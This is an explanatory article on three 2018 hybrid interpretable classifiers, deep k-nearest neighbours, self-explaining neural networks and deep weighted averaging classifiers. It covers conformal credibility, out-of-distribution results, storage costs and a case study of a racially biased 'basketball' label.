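# Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, Self-Explaining Neural Networks and Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers

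## Transparent decision rules and learned features before 2018

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks dominate the field because they are accurate on images and text, but it is hard to tell why a network chose one class over another, because it computes its answer through many steps of arithmetic on numbers that don't correspond to named concepts. Older statistical methods are often easier to follow. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can check a diagnosis based on the five most similar past patients or on a short sum of risk factors.

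A hybrid classifier uses a neural network to turn the input into features and a decision rule that a person can follow to turn the features into a class. Researchers proposed three designs of this kind in 2018: deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) in March, which classifies by a vote among similar training examples; self-explaining neural networks (SENNs) in June, which add up a few weighted concept scores; and deep weighted averaging classifiers (DWACs) in November, which average the labels of training examples. The decision rules are decades older than these designs. In all three, a person can follow the last step but not the steps that produce the features, so it is an open question how much of a decision the last step explains.

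### From an input to a class

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The first list is the raw input, such as the 3,072 numbers that encode a small colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. Every later list is an embedding, or learned representation, of the input.

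The network learns these features from labelled examples, without anyone designing them by hand. Training begins with random weights. For each batch of examples, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes how the early layers of a network that recognises objects typically respond to shapes and colours, and later layers combine these into parts of objects.

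In most classifiers the last step has two parts. The network first computes one score per class, as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final embedding. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, write $f(x)$ for the embedding of an input $x$, and $W$ and $b$ for the weights of the last layer. The scores are then $h = W f(x) + b$, and the output for class $k$ out of $c$ classes is

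$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} \exp(h_j)}$$

Scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

This last step is already a simple rule. Anyone with access to the network can list how much each number in the embedding added to the score for "cat": number 41 added 2.3, say, and number 42 took away 0.7. But the list doesn't explain the score, because number 41 doesn't stand for anything a person could name, and its value depends on all the weights in the layers below, often more than a million. A simple last step therefore explains little unless it refers to things that a person can inspect. The hybrids of 2018 differ from an ordinary network mainly in this last step, which refers to training examples in DkNN and DWAC and to concepts in a SENN.

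The softmax output does not explain a prediction any better, and it is also a poor guide to confidence. It depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 give the same 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 as before, so an input that matches no class well can get the same softmax values as one that matches "cat" closely. Papernot and McDaniel point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. Networks often assign a higher softmax value to the wrong class on such an input than they gave to the right class on the original. Low values are also hard to interpret. When two classes get equal values, the input may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data.

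### Three rules that a person can follow

The k-nearest-neighbours rule, which Cover and Hart analysed in 1967, finds the $k$ training examples closest to a new input, under some measure of distance, and predicts the most common class among them. The list of neighbours explains the prediction. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of methods for explaining models, Arrieta and colleagues (2019) compare the rule to the way people decide from experience of similar past cases. They add that a user can probe the rule by looking at the neighbours and at how the prediction changes with $k$.

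A vote counts the nearest neighbour and the $k$-th nearest equally, and ignores the next one altogether. The weighted average that Nadaraya and Watson each proposed in 1964 has no such cut-off. Every training example contributes, and closer ones contribute more. The method was first a tool for regression, that is, for predicting a number $y$ from an input $x$:

$$\hat{m}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i \, K(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x, x_j)}$$

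Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the training inputs, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are their known values, and $K$ is a kernel, a function that is large when two inputs are close and shrinks as they move apart. The bell-shaped Gaussian curve is a common choice. Dividing by the sum of the kernel values makes the weights add up to one. For classification, $y_i$ is set to 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and to 0 otherwise, and the result is used as the probability of class $k$. Suppose the training data consist of two cats, with kernel values of 0.9 and 0.5, and a dog, with a kernel value of 0.1. The probability of "cat" is then 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93.

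As with the neighbours' vote, the whole explanation is a list of training examples, but here each one has a weight. If the new input were so far from all three animals that the kernel values were a thousand times smaller, the division would still give 0.93. Like softmax, the Nadaraya-Watson probability therefore doesn't show when an input is far from all the training examples. To see that, a person would have to look at the kernel values before the division.

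The third rule is the linear model, $f(x) = a_0 + a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_N x_N$. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, count it among the most readable models because each coefficient $a_i$ is the sensitivity of the output to feature $x_i$. The features' contributions also add up to a sum that one can check by hand, and no feature changes the effect of another. For example, if a credit score falls by 12 points for each missed payment, it does so whatever the applicant's income.

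These virtues have conditions. Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency, each of which includes the ones below it:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole of it in thought.
- It is *decomposable* if a person can make sense of every input, parameter and calculation separately.
- It is *algorithmically transparent* if a person can at least understand, with mathematical tools, the procedure that leads from input to output.

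A linear model is simulatable with six familiar variables but not with six thousand, and it is not decomposable either if the variables come from complicated processing. For nearest neighbours, the level of transparency depends on the features, the distance function and the size of $k$. The audience matters too. Arrieta and colleagues cite an experiment on presenting regression results in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46 percent when they saw natural frequencies ("3 out of 100").

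### Why the rules need learned features

All three rules work well when someone has already chosen a modest number of meaningful features, which raw images and text don't provide. Shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel value, so by pixel distance the shifted cat may be further from the original than a picture of a dog against the same background. Similarly, two reviews that praise a film in different words may share no more vocabulary than a review and a recipe.

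The problem gets worse as the number of features grows, because the training examples become sparse and it becomes unclear what counts as close. Card and colleagues name this "curse of dimensionality" as the main limitation of the Nadaraya-Watson method. With thousands of features, the nearest example is often hardly closer than the average one, so a list of "neighbours" means little. One text collection in their experiments had a vocabulary of 144,000 words, each a separate feature.

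The linear model fails on pixels because it must give each pixel one fixed coefficient, but whether a bright spot in the upper left corner counts for or against "cat" depends on the surrounding pixels. Even when such a model predicts tolerably well, nobody can use a table of pixel coefficients as a reason for its prediction.

A trained network gives the rules a space in which distances carry information that pixel distances do not. This embedding can be much smaller than the input, and training arranges it so that inputs of the same class tend to lie close together. Card and colleagues trained a DWAC on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with an embedding of only two dimensions so that they could plot it. Shoes, sandals and boots ended up in one region, and shirts lay in the middle of related classes such as pullovers and T-shirts.

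The drawback is that a neural network now computes the distance. Under the criteria in the survey by Arrieta and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour model with complex features or distance functions has only algorithmic transparency, and multi-layer networks lack even that. Card and colleagues concede that it remains hard to explain *why* their own model weighted the training examples as it did. A person can see that the prediction "trousers" came from these four pictures of trousers, but not what made them similar to the input picture in the network's representation.

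### Predicting with the explanation, or explaining afterwards

The idea of explaining a network by its training examples is almost twenty years older than the hybrids. Papernot and McDaniel credit it to Caruana and colleagues, whose 1999 method of case-based explanation used a network with a single layer of learned features. The method passes a new case through the network, compares its representation with those of the training cases, and presents the closest training cases as the explanation.

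Case-based explanation differs from a hybrid because the network predicts in the usual way and the neighbours play no part in the decision. A doctor who sees four similar patients, all with pneumonia, learns that the network represents them much like the new patient, but not that they led to the diagnosis. The network might have given another answer despite them. Card and colleagues make the same criticism of the common practice of looking up a test input's nearest neighbours, because when a network maps inputs directly to probabilities, the neighbours only approximate what the model does. In a DWAC, the last step uses the neighbours themselves, so changing their labels would change the prediction by a calculable amount.

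An explanation is *post hoc* if a separate procedure produces it for a model that already exists. The best-known example is LIME, which can explain an image classifier by covering up patches of the picture, recording how the output changes, and fitting a small linear model to the results. A SENN also explains its predictions with a linear sum, but it computes the prediction from that sum, whereas LIME's sum only approximates a prediction the classifier made in some other way, and the approximation may be poor. Ji and colleagues give this doubt about fidelity as a reason for the growing interest in networks with built-in explanations. A built-in explanation removes the doubt about the decision rule, but it doesn't explain the layers underneath.

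The surveys draw these distinctions differently. Papernot and McDaniel describe DkNN as a hybrid classifier because it combines nearest neighbours with a network's representations. Of the three models, Arrieta and colleagues discuss only DkNN under the heading "Hybrid Transparent and Black-box Methods". Their criterion is loose, covering any pairing of an opaque network with a more interpretable model, such as a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. It therefore includes both DkNN and "twin" systems, in which a nearest-neighbour model retrieves cases to explain a network's output. The heading is in the survey's chapter on post-hoc techniques, which is an odd place for DkNN because its neighbours make the prediction.

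*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2024 workshop paper by Quesada, del Jesus and González, classes all three models as hybrid, its term for any model that combines a deep network with an inherently interpretable technique. This grouping fits best, but the paper wrongly describes DWAC as a weighted average of the outputs of several classifiers. DWAC has one network and averages over training labels. Ji and colleagues instead sort models by the form of the explanation, and place SENN among "attribution-based" networks, which assign each feature a share of the prediction.

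### Conformal prediction

A list of neighbours shows what a prediction is based on, but a user also needs to know how strong that support is relative to what is typical for the data. DkNN and DWAC both measure this with conformal prediction, a method from statistics that works on top of any classifier.

It starts from a nonconformity score, a number $\eta(x,k)$ that is high when input $x$ with proposed label $k$ fits the training data badly. The simplest choice is the classifier's probability for $k$ with a minus sign in front. Another is the number of nearby training examples with a different label. Such a number means little in isolation, so one compares it with the scores of a calibration set: labelled examples that took no part in training. The p-value of label $k$ is the fraction of the $n$ calibration examples that fit their own true labels no better than $x$ fits $k$:

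$$p(x,k) = \frac{\#\{\, j : \eta(x_j, y_j) \ge \eta(x,k) \,\}}{n}$$

If 640 of 1,000 calibration images have a score at least as high as a new image of a handwritten digit has with the label "7", the p-value of "7" is 0.64. One then picks a tolerable error rate $\varepsilon$ and predicts every label whose p-value exceeds it. If "1" has a p-value of 0.03 and the remaining digits are all below 0.01, the prediction is "7" alone at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, both "7" and "1" at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the empty set at $\varepsilon = 0.7$.

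With two summary numbers, the user doesn't have to choose $\varepsilon$. *Credibility* is the largest p-value, here 0.64, and a low value means the training data support no label well. *Confidence* is one minus the second-largest p-value, here 0.97, and a high value means no other label has much support. An image of a shoe could well receive high confidence and low credibility if it looked a little like a "7" and even less like any other digit.

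The attraction of the method is its guarantee. The predicted set contains the true label with probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the classifier and whatever the nonconformity score, provided that the test input and the calibration examples are *exchangeable*. This means that shuffling their order would leave their joint probability unchanged, as is the case when they are independent draws from one source. The reasoning is short. If the new input is just another draw, its score under its true label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking among the calibration scores. The true label's p-value is then spread about evenly between 0 and 1, and it falls to $\varepsilon$ or below in about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. (With the simple formula above the error rate can exceed $\varepsilon$ by a sliver, around a tenth of a percentage point for 1,000 calibration examples.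 A common correction adds one to both the count and $n$.)

A bad score does not break the guarantee, but it makes the sets too large to be useful. For example, a set of all ten digits always contains the correct one but does not help identify it.

When a classifier is usually right, the largest p-value nearly always belongs to the true label, so credibility, like the true label's p-value, is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 on ordinary data. About one ordinary input in ten will have a credibility below 0.1, and a classifier with 99 percent accuracy gets at least nine in ten of those inputs right, even if all its errors fall among them. A credibility of 0.3 is therefore a rank among ordinary examples, not a 30 percent chance of being correct. The spread is only roughly even because scores that are whole-number counts produce ties, and every input with the lowest possible score gets a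 p-value of 1. Papernot and McDaniel's plots broadly fit this pattern. On ordinary test images, DkNN's credibility ranged widely, most clearly on photographs of house numbers, while the softmax value was almost always above 0.8.

Confidence can be misread in a similar way. The guarantee means that at most about 8 percent of *all* inputs will be misclassified with at least 92 percent confidence. If few inputs reach that level, the error rate among them could be much higher than 8 percent. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Card and colleagues' statement that, of predictions made with 92 percent confidence, one would expect 92 percent to be correct.

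The guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails in the cases where a warning would be most valuable. An image that an attacker has altered does not come from the same source as the calibration set, and neither does an out-of-distribution input, one of a kind absent from the training data. Credibility may still drop for these inputs, and Papernot and McDaniel, as well as Card and colleagues, rely on it to do so. Whether it drops depends on where the network places the input among the training examples, and can only be determined by experiment.

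## Deep k-nearest neighbours, March 2018

Papernot and McDaniel, computer scientists at Pennsylvania State University, designed DkNN for networks that are already trained. It changes only the procedure for making a prediction, not the network itself. DkNN looks up similar cases in every layer and takes the prediction from their labels, whereas the 1999 method of Caruana and colleagues looked them up in a single layer and used the network's own prediction.

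The method uses every layer because errors can develop as an input passes through the network. If the network classes a photograph of a panda as a school bus, some layer must have moved its representation away from the pandas and towards the buses. Its neighbours in the last layer would all be buses, so checking that layer alone would not reveal the error, but its neighbours in the early layers would be pandas. Papernot and McDaniel treat this disagreement as a sign that the training data don't support the prediction. The argument assumes that the early layers already group inputs by class to some extent, which is only partly true.

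### From stored layers to a prediction

DkNN needs a trained network with $l$ layers, the labelled training examples and a calibration set. Before making any predictions, one runs all the training examples through the network and stores the output of each layer. Each new input $x$ then goes through five steps:

1. The network processes $x$, and DkNN records the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, DkNN finds the $k$ training examples whose stored outputs are closest to the output for $x$.
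3. For each candidate label $j$, DkNN counts the neighbours that have some other label and adds up these counts over all the layers. The total is the nonconformity score.
4. DkNN turns the score into a p-value by ranking it against the scores of the calibration examples.
5. DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports the prediction's confidence and credibility.

If $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ is the list of the $k$ neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, the score is

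$$\eta(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \#\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \,\}$$

The nonconformity score for label $j$ runs from 0, when every neighbour at every layer has label $j$, to $l \times k$, when none does. The procedure is not specific to images, and researchers applied it to text classifiers within the year.

"Closest" here means having the highest cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ and ignores their overall size:

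$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If all the lists are first scaled to length 1, then $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so cosine similarity and straight-line distance rank the neighbours the same way. The attack study *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) uses this equivalence to simplify its equations.

Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing to avoid comparing the new input with every training example at every layer, as an exact search would. This method assigns each list of numbers a short code, and similar lists often get the same code. In the simplest version, one draws random planes through the origin, and a list's code records which side of each plane it lies on. Two lists nine degrees apart lie on the same side of a random plane 95 percent of the time, so with ten planes they share a code about 60 percent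 of the time. Two lists at right angles share a code about once in a thousand times. The search examines only the examples that share a code with the input. With five independent sets of ten planes, the chance of missing a neighbour nine degrees away falls to about 1 percent. Papernot and McDaniel used a more refined scheme, but it is also approximate, so the neighbours DkNN finds are not guaranteed to be the nearest.

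### A worked example

Suppose a network has three layers, $k$ is 5, and the possible labels are "cat", "dog" and "fox". For a new photograph, the search finds these neighbours:

- at layer 1: cat, cat, cat, dog, fox
- at layer 2: cat, cat, cat, cat, dog
- at layer 3: cat, cat, cat, cat, cat

Twelve of the fifteen neighbours are cats, so three count against "cat". Suppose also that ten calibration photographs, scored against their true labels, have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 13. (Only two neighbours of the last photograph share its true label, so DkNN would misclassify it.) Five of the ten scores are 3 or higher, so the p-value for "cat" is 0.5.

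| Label | Neighbours with this label | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 12 | 3 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| dog | 2 | 13 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| fox | 1 | 14 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

DkNN predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9 (one minus the p-value of "dog"). The support for "cat" is about average for this classifier, and neither of the other labels has much support.

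Suppose another photograph also has five cats as its neighbours at layer 3, but has two cats, two dogs and a fox at layer 1, and two cats, a dog and two foxes at layer 2. The score of "cat" rises to 6, and only two calibration photographs score that high, so its p-value is 0.2. "Dog" and "fox" both score 12 and have a p-value of 0.1. The prediction is again "cat" with a confidence of 0.9, but the different neighbours at layers 1 and 2, which a method using only the last layer would miss, lower the credibility from 0.5 to 0.2.

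### What the vote counts

The p-values do not change which label is predicted. If $n_j$ of the neighbours have label $j$, that label's score is $lk - n_j$, and a lower score never gives a lower p-value. The label with the most neighbours therefore has the largest p-value, though another label may tie with it. The documentation for scio's *DkNN*, a current software implementation, also describes the basic method as equivalent to counting neighbours by class. A user who wants only the predicted label can skip the calibration set.

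DkNN counts the neighbours from every layer equally. In the 2018 experiments, $k$ was 75 and DkNN used every layer of small networks, including the final layer of class scores, which gave 300 neighbours over four layers for digits and 375 over five layers for traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours of an ordinary image have a greater variety of labels in the early layers than in the later ones. This makes sense if early layers respond to shapes and colours, since a red triangle resembles many traffic signs. But it also means that many votes come from examples that resemble the input in ways unrelated to its class.

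It also limits how well the vote works as an explanation. Each step is easy to follow, but nobody will look through 300 pictures to understand why the network classified a digit as a 7. In practice, someone will select a handful of neighbours to show, and these may not be representative of the vote.

DkNN uses distance only to choose the neighbours. Once it has its 75 examples at a layer, it counts them equally, however far each is from the input. A low credibility means that the neighbours disagree to an unusual degree. An input could therefore be very far from all the training data and still get a high credibility if its neighbours share a label.

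### Results on familiar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign). They set aside 750 test images each from MNIST and SVHN and 850 from GTSRB for calibration, and evaluated the classifiers on the rest. On MNIST, the plain network was 99.2 percent accurate and DkNN was 99.1 percent accurate, a difference of about nine images. DkNN was slightly more accurate than the plain network on SVHN, with 90.9 against 90.6 percent, and on GTSRB, with 93.6 against 93.4 percent.

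Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, repeated the comparison with the same network designs. Their team included Papernot, who had since moved to the University of Toronto. The plain network and DkNN again differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on these three collections, and DkNN was 0.8 points behind on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Replacing softmax with a vote of neighbours therefore lowers accuracy by almost nothing, at least on small and fairly easy tasks. This is not very surprising, because both rules use the same features and training has already separated the classes in the later layers. In their non-technical account of the method, *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst (2019) write that the two rules usually differ on inputs where the network was wrong or uncertain.

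Papernot and McDaniel also used DkNN to look for errors in the data. They searched the test sets for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. Some of the MNIST and SVHN images they found were plainly mislabelled, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. Others were ambiguous. One writer seemed to have corrected a 5 into a 0, and two house-number images were labelled with a digit partly visible at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. The same search found nothing in GTSRB. This is a practical use of credibility, but Papernot and McDaniel don't report how many errors they found or compare their method with the obvious alternative of looking for images where softmax confidently predicts a different label.

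They were less successful in showing that credibility is well calibrated. They sorted predictions into bins by credibility and compared each bin's average accuracy with its credibility, reasoning that predictions with a credibility of 0.3 should be right about 30 percent of the time. They concede that softmax appears to do better on this test. But credibility is a rank, not a probability of being correct, so a poor result on this test is not a flaw in the method.

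### Results on unfamiliar images

An image that belongs to none of the classes should get a low credibility. To test this, Papernot and McDaniel showed the MNIST classifier images from NotMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in computer fonts, and showed the SVHN classifier the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They also rotated the ordinary test images of both collections by 45 degrees. The mean credibility was 6 percent on NotMNIST, where the mean of the highest softmax value was 33 percent, and 15 percent on CIFAR-10, where the softmax mean was 52 percent. On the rotated images it was 9 against 31 percent for MNIST and 18 against 33 percent for SVHN. (The introduction to their paper claims a credibility below 10 percent on such inputs, which holds only for MNIST.)

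Papernot and McDaniel conclude from these figures that credibility is better calibrated than softmax on unfamiliar inputs. However, the two scores are on different scales, and credibility is also much lower on familiar inputs. For ordinary test images, Dziedzic and colleagues report mean credibility of 0.66 on MNIST and 0.45 on SVHN, compared with softmax means of 0.99 and 0.92. Halving every credibility value would make the means on NotMNIST and CIFAR-10 look even better without making letters any easier to distinguish from digits.

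In practice, a method needs a threshold that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. To compare the two methods fairly, one can set their thresholds so that both accept the same share of ordinary images, then count the unfamiliar images each accepts. For MNIST, Dziedzic and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.974 for softmax and 0.05 for credibility, and each method accepted 95.6 percent of the ordinary test images. On the other collections, each accepted about 90 percent. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, so lower is better.

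| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax accepts (%) | DkNN accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 20.0 | 23.5 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 6.8 | 30.0 |
| MNIST | rotated MNIST | 39.9 | 43.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 77.4 | 41.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 74.8 | 44.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | rotated Fashion-MNIST | 67.5 | 25.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 32.2 |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5 | 33.0 |
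| SVHN | rotated SVHN | 53.5 | 16.5 |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9 | 28.1 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4 | 30.9 |
| GTSRB | rotated GTSRB | 55.6 | 57.2 |

DkNN does better than softmax in all six tests with networks trained on Fashion-MNIST or SVHN, often by a wide margin, but worse in all six with networks trained on MNIST or GTSRB. Softmax is slightly ahead on NotMNIST, where the 2018 means suggested a fivefold advantage for DkNN. The rotated images are a less clear test because a rotated digit still has a correct label. Each method correctly classified about 80 percent of the rotated MNIST images it accepted.

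Dziedzic and colleagues also report a mean softmax value of 0.94 on NotMNIST, where Papernot and McDaniel reported 0.33 with the same network design. The credibility figure was 6 percent in both papers. Papernot and Frosst describe the softmax values on much of NotMNIST as medium to high, which doesn't fit well with 0.33 either. The size of the original gap between softmax and credibility is therefore uncertain, even apart from the question of scale.

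An experiment in the same 2022 paper shows that DkNN's vote can fail to flag points unlike the training data. The experiment used a small network trained to tell apart three round clusters of points on a plane, and tested it on new points centred ten standard deviations from the middle of one cluster. With a threshold that accepted 96.5 percent of ordinary points, DkNN accepted all of the distant points and 99.9 percent of a tight group in the gap between the clusters. The distant points were probably accepted because their neighbours all came from the nearest cluster, which made the vote unanimous. Softmax did little better, accepting all of the distant points and 91.5 percent of those in the gap. The paper's own method, which uses distances as well as labels, accepted none in either group.

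Dziedzic and colleagues call DkNN's uncertainty estimate "not statistically well-founded". This criticism seems too harsh for ordinary inputs, which the conformal guarantee covers, but it is fair for unfamiliar ones. Later work on detecting unfamiliar inputs usually compares detectors under matched conditions, often by the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports that, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, this share was 12 percent for a detector based on distances to neighbours and 50 percent for softmax. The two networks were trained differently, however, so the detectors may not account for the whole difference.

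In 2019, Papernot and Frosst made it clearer how much the features matter by changing how the network learns and leaving the vote alone. They added a term to the training objective that controls how close examples of the same class lie compared with examples of different classes. DkNN improved when training pushed the classes to mix in the hidden layers, as long as the last layer still separated them, although one would expect it to work best when each class forms a tight group. In a plot for a network trained this way on SVHN, the CIFAR-10 images were easier to separate from the house numbers. Papernot and Frosst suggest that mixing makes the network learn similarities that are not tied to any one class, so that an unfamiliar image shares few features with the training data and ends up further away from them. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the result shows that the same transparent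 rule can give quite different credibility values depending on a training choice that is not visible in the neighbours.

### The photograph classed as "basketball"

The evidence that DkNN's neighbours explain predictions comes from a single case study. In it, a widely used image classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball". The classifier is a ResNet, a type of very deep network, trained on ImageNet's more than one million photographs.

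Papernot and McDaniel took the case from *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* by Stock and Cisse (2017), who suspected racial bias. Stock and Cisse altered basketball images in small steps designed to make the network err. They called an image a prototype if the network still classified it correctly after ten steps, and a criticism if one step was enough to change the answer. At least one black person appears in 53 percent of the basketball training images, 78 percent of the prototypes and about 20 percent of the criticisms. For white people, the figures are 55, 44 and 90 percent. Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in people's skin colour. In each pair, the network labelled the picture showing a black person as "basketball" and gave the other picture a different label.

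Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images nearest to the Obama photograph to explain the label. The images show seven black and three white basketball players, many dressed in white and with their arms in similar positions to Obama's. Many also show a ball in the air near the top, similar in colour to the football in the photograph. The researchers therefore conjectured that the football contributed to the label. When they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players dressed in white on a green background, often with a hand raised.

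Here the neighbours gave two researchers a plausible idea they could test, which is a real use for an explanation. But the label came from the ResNet itself rather than from a DkNN vote, and the ten neighbours came only from its last hidden layer, whereas DkNN would have used every layer. More importantly, Papernot and McDaniel searched only among images of the class the network had predicted. The neighbours of an image labelled "basketball" were therefore certain to show basketball, even if pictures of American football were closer. A full DkNN vote would have shown how many of the nearest images belonged to other classes, and so whether the training data supported the label. The case is therefore an example of explaining a network afterwards by similar cases, as Caruana and colleagues had done in 1999.

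The cropping test only weakly supports the conjecture about the ball, because cropping also changes the framing and removes some of the background, and the test used only one photograph. Replacing the ball with a patch of sky in several pictures would have been a cleaner test. The cropping test also doesn't require neighbours, since anyone with access to the network can crop an image and see whether the label changes.

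The case provides even less evidence about skin colour. Obama's skin is the same in both versions of the photograph, so the change of label shows that skin colour alone was not enough to produce "basketball", but it may still have contributed. Papernot and McDaniel write that both skin colour and the ball contributed, but their evidence for this comes from the earlier study. Seven black players out of ten is not striking either, because ten images drawn at random from a class in which 53 percent show a black person would include at least seven such images between a fifth and a quarter of the time.

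No one outside the research team took part. Papernot and McDaniel treat an application such as finding bias as a substitute for a test of interpretability. This is an accepted approach, but it does not show whether seeing the ten pictures would help a user understand the classifier better. People tend to notice features they can name, such as a ball, a pose or a white shirt, but the network may have matched the images on something else.

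### Memory and search

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which no longer needs its training data after training, DkNN must keep the output of every layer for every training example, as well as the examples themselves if anyone is to look at them. The four layers of the network used for MNIST produce 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers, or 15,882 for each image. For 60,000 training images this comes to about 950 million numbers, which take up 3.8 gigabytes at the usual precision. The network itself has about 710,000 weights, which take up less than 3 megabytes. Nearly four fifths of the storage goes to the first layer, whose neighbours are the least informative about the class.

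The storage required grows in proportion to the number of examples and the total size of the layers, so large networks need far more. In a common ResNet, the last hidden layer has 2,048 numbers, and storing them for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. The output of an early stage can have 800,000 numbers per image, which would take about 4 terabytes. This may be one reason the basketball study used only the last hidden layer.

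Searching also takes much more computation than running the network. An exact search through the stored MNIST layers takes about 950 million multiplications for each new image, while the network needs fewer than 9 million. As *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes for a related method, the time for an exact search grows linearly with the number of training examples. Hashing avoids most of the comparisons, and approximate searches can handle very large collections. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which raises the question of whether DkNN scales, cites a system that searches more than a billion images. That system shows that the search is feasible, but its neighbours do not vote on the final prediction, so it does not show that a vote over every layer of a large network would be accurate.

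One can also store less by replacing the training examples with the centres of a few clusters. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* does this on CIFAR-10, where its score for telling normal from abnormal images (100 is perfect) fell only from 92.5 to between 91.6 and 92.0 with just one to ten centres. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, apply a similar idea to several layers of a network. They describe each input by the sequence of clusters it passes through, and report that this needs orders of magnitude less storage than DkNN. But a cluster centre is an average of many examples, so users lose the real examples that made the neighbours useful as an explanation, such as a similar patient whose record a doctor could look up.

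## Self-explaining neural networks, June 2018

DkNN works with an existing network, but a self-explaining neural network has to be trained as a new model because the explanation is part of its design. Unlike DkNN, it explains a prediction as a short sum of concept values, each multiplied by a relevance score.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, arrived at this design by making the linear model more flexible in three steps. They wanted to keep the linear model's readable coefficients, simple addition, and use of observed or measured features.

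### From fixed coefficients to concepts

The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input. Leaving out the constant term, the prediction becomes

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x = \sum_{i} \theta_i(x)\, x_i$$

where a neural network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$ anew for each input. A bright pixel can now count for "cat" in one photograph and against it in another.

This idea was about a year old. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, had trained networks to produce a separate linear model for each case. One task was to classify groups of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. A network took satellite images of the area as input and set the coefficients for 65 variables from a household survey, such as the reliability of the water source. It learned to use two sets of coefficients, one mostly for towns and the other mostly for the countryside.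 A person can read both sets and see why there might be two. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, report an accuracy of 81.5 percent for this model, compared with 75.7 percent for a single linear model on the survey variables.

Variable coefficients can improve accuracy much more than this. On MNIST, a linear model on the pixels of shrunken images had an error rate of 8 percent. A pixel model of the same form, but with a network setting the coefficients for each image, had an error rate of 0.76 percent, about the same as an ordinary image network.

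This is also the danger of the approach, because a network that can use any coefficients for any input can express any prediction as a sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. Al-Shedivat and colleagues dealt with the problem by allowing only mixtures of a fixed set of linear models (32 in the Uganda study). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead require the coefficients to change slowly, so that similar inputs get almost the same ones. The model should then behave like a linear model around any given input, even if the coefficients are very different elsewhere.

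The second step replaces raw features such as pixels with concepts. A doctor who examines a tumour thinks of how rough, irregular or elongated the tissue looks, not of pixels. If $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in $x$, the prediction from $k$ concepts is

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

An expert can design the concepts, or they can be averages over image patches or distances to a few typical examples. A second neural network, the concept encoder, can also learn them from the data. Setting $h(x) = x$ uses the raw features as the concepts, which is reasonable for a table with a dozen meaningful columns.

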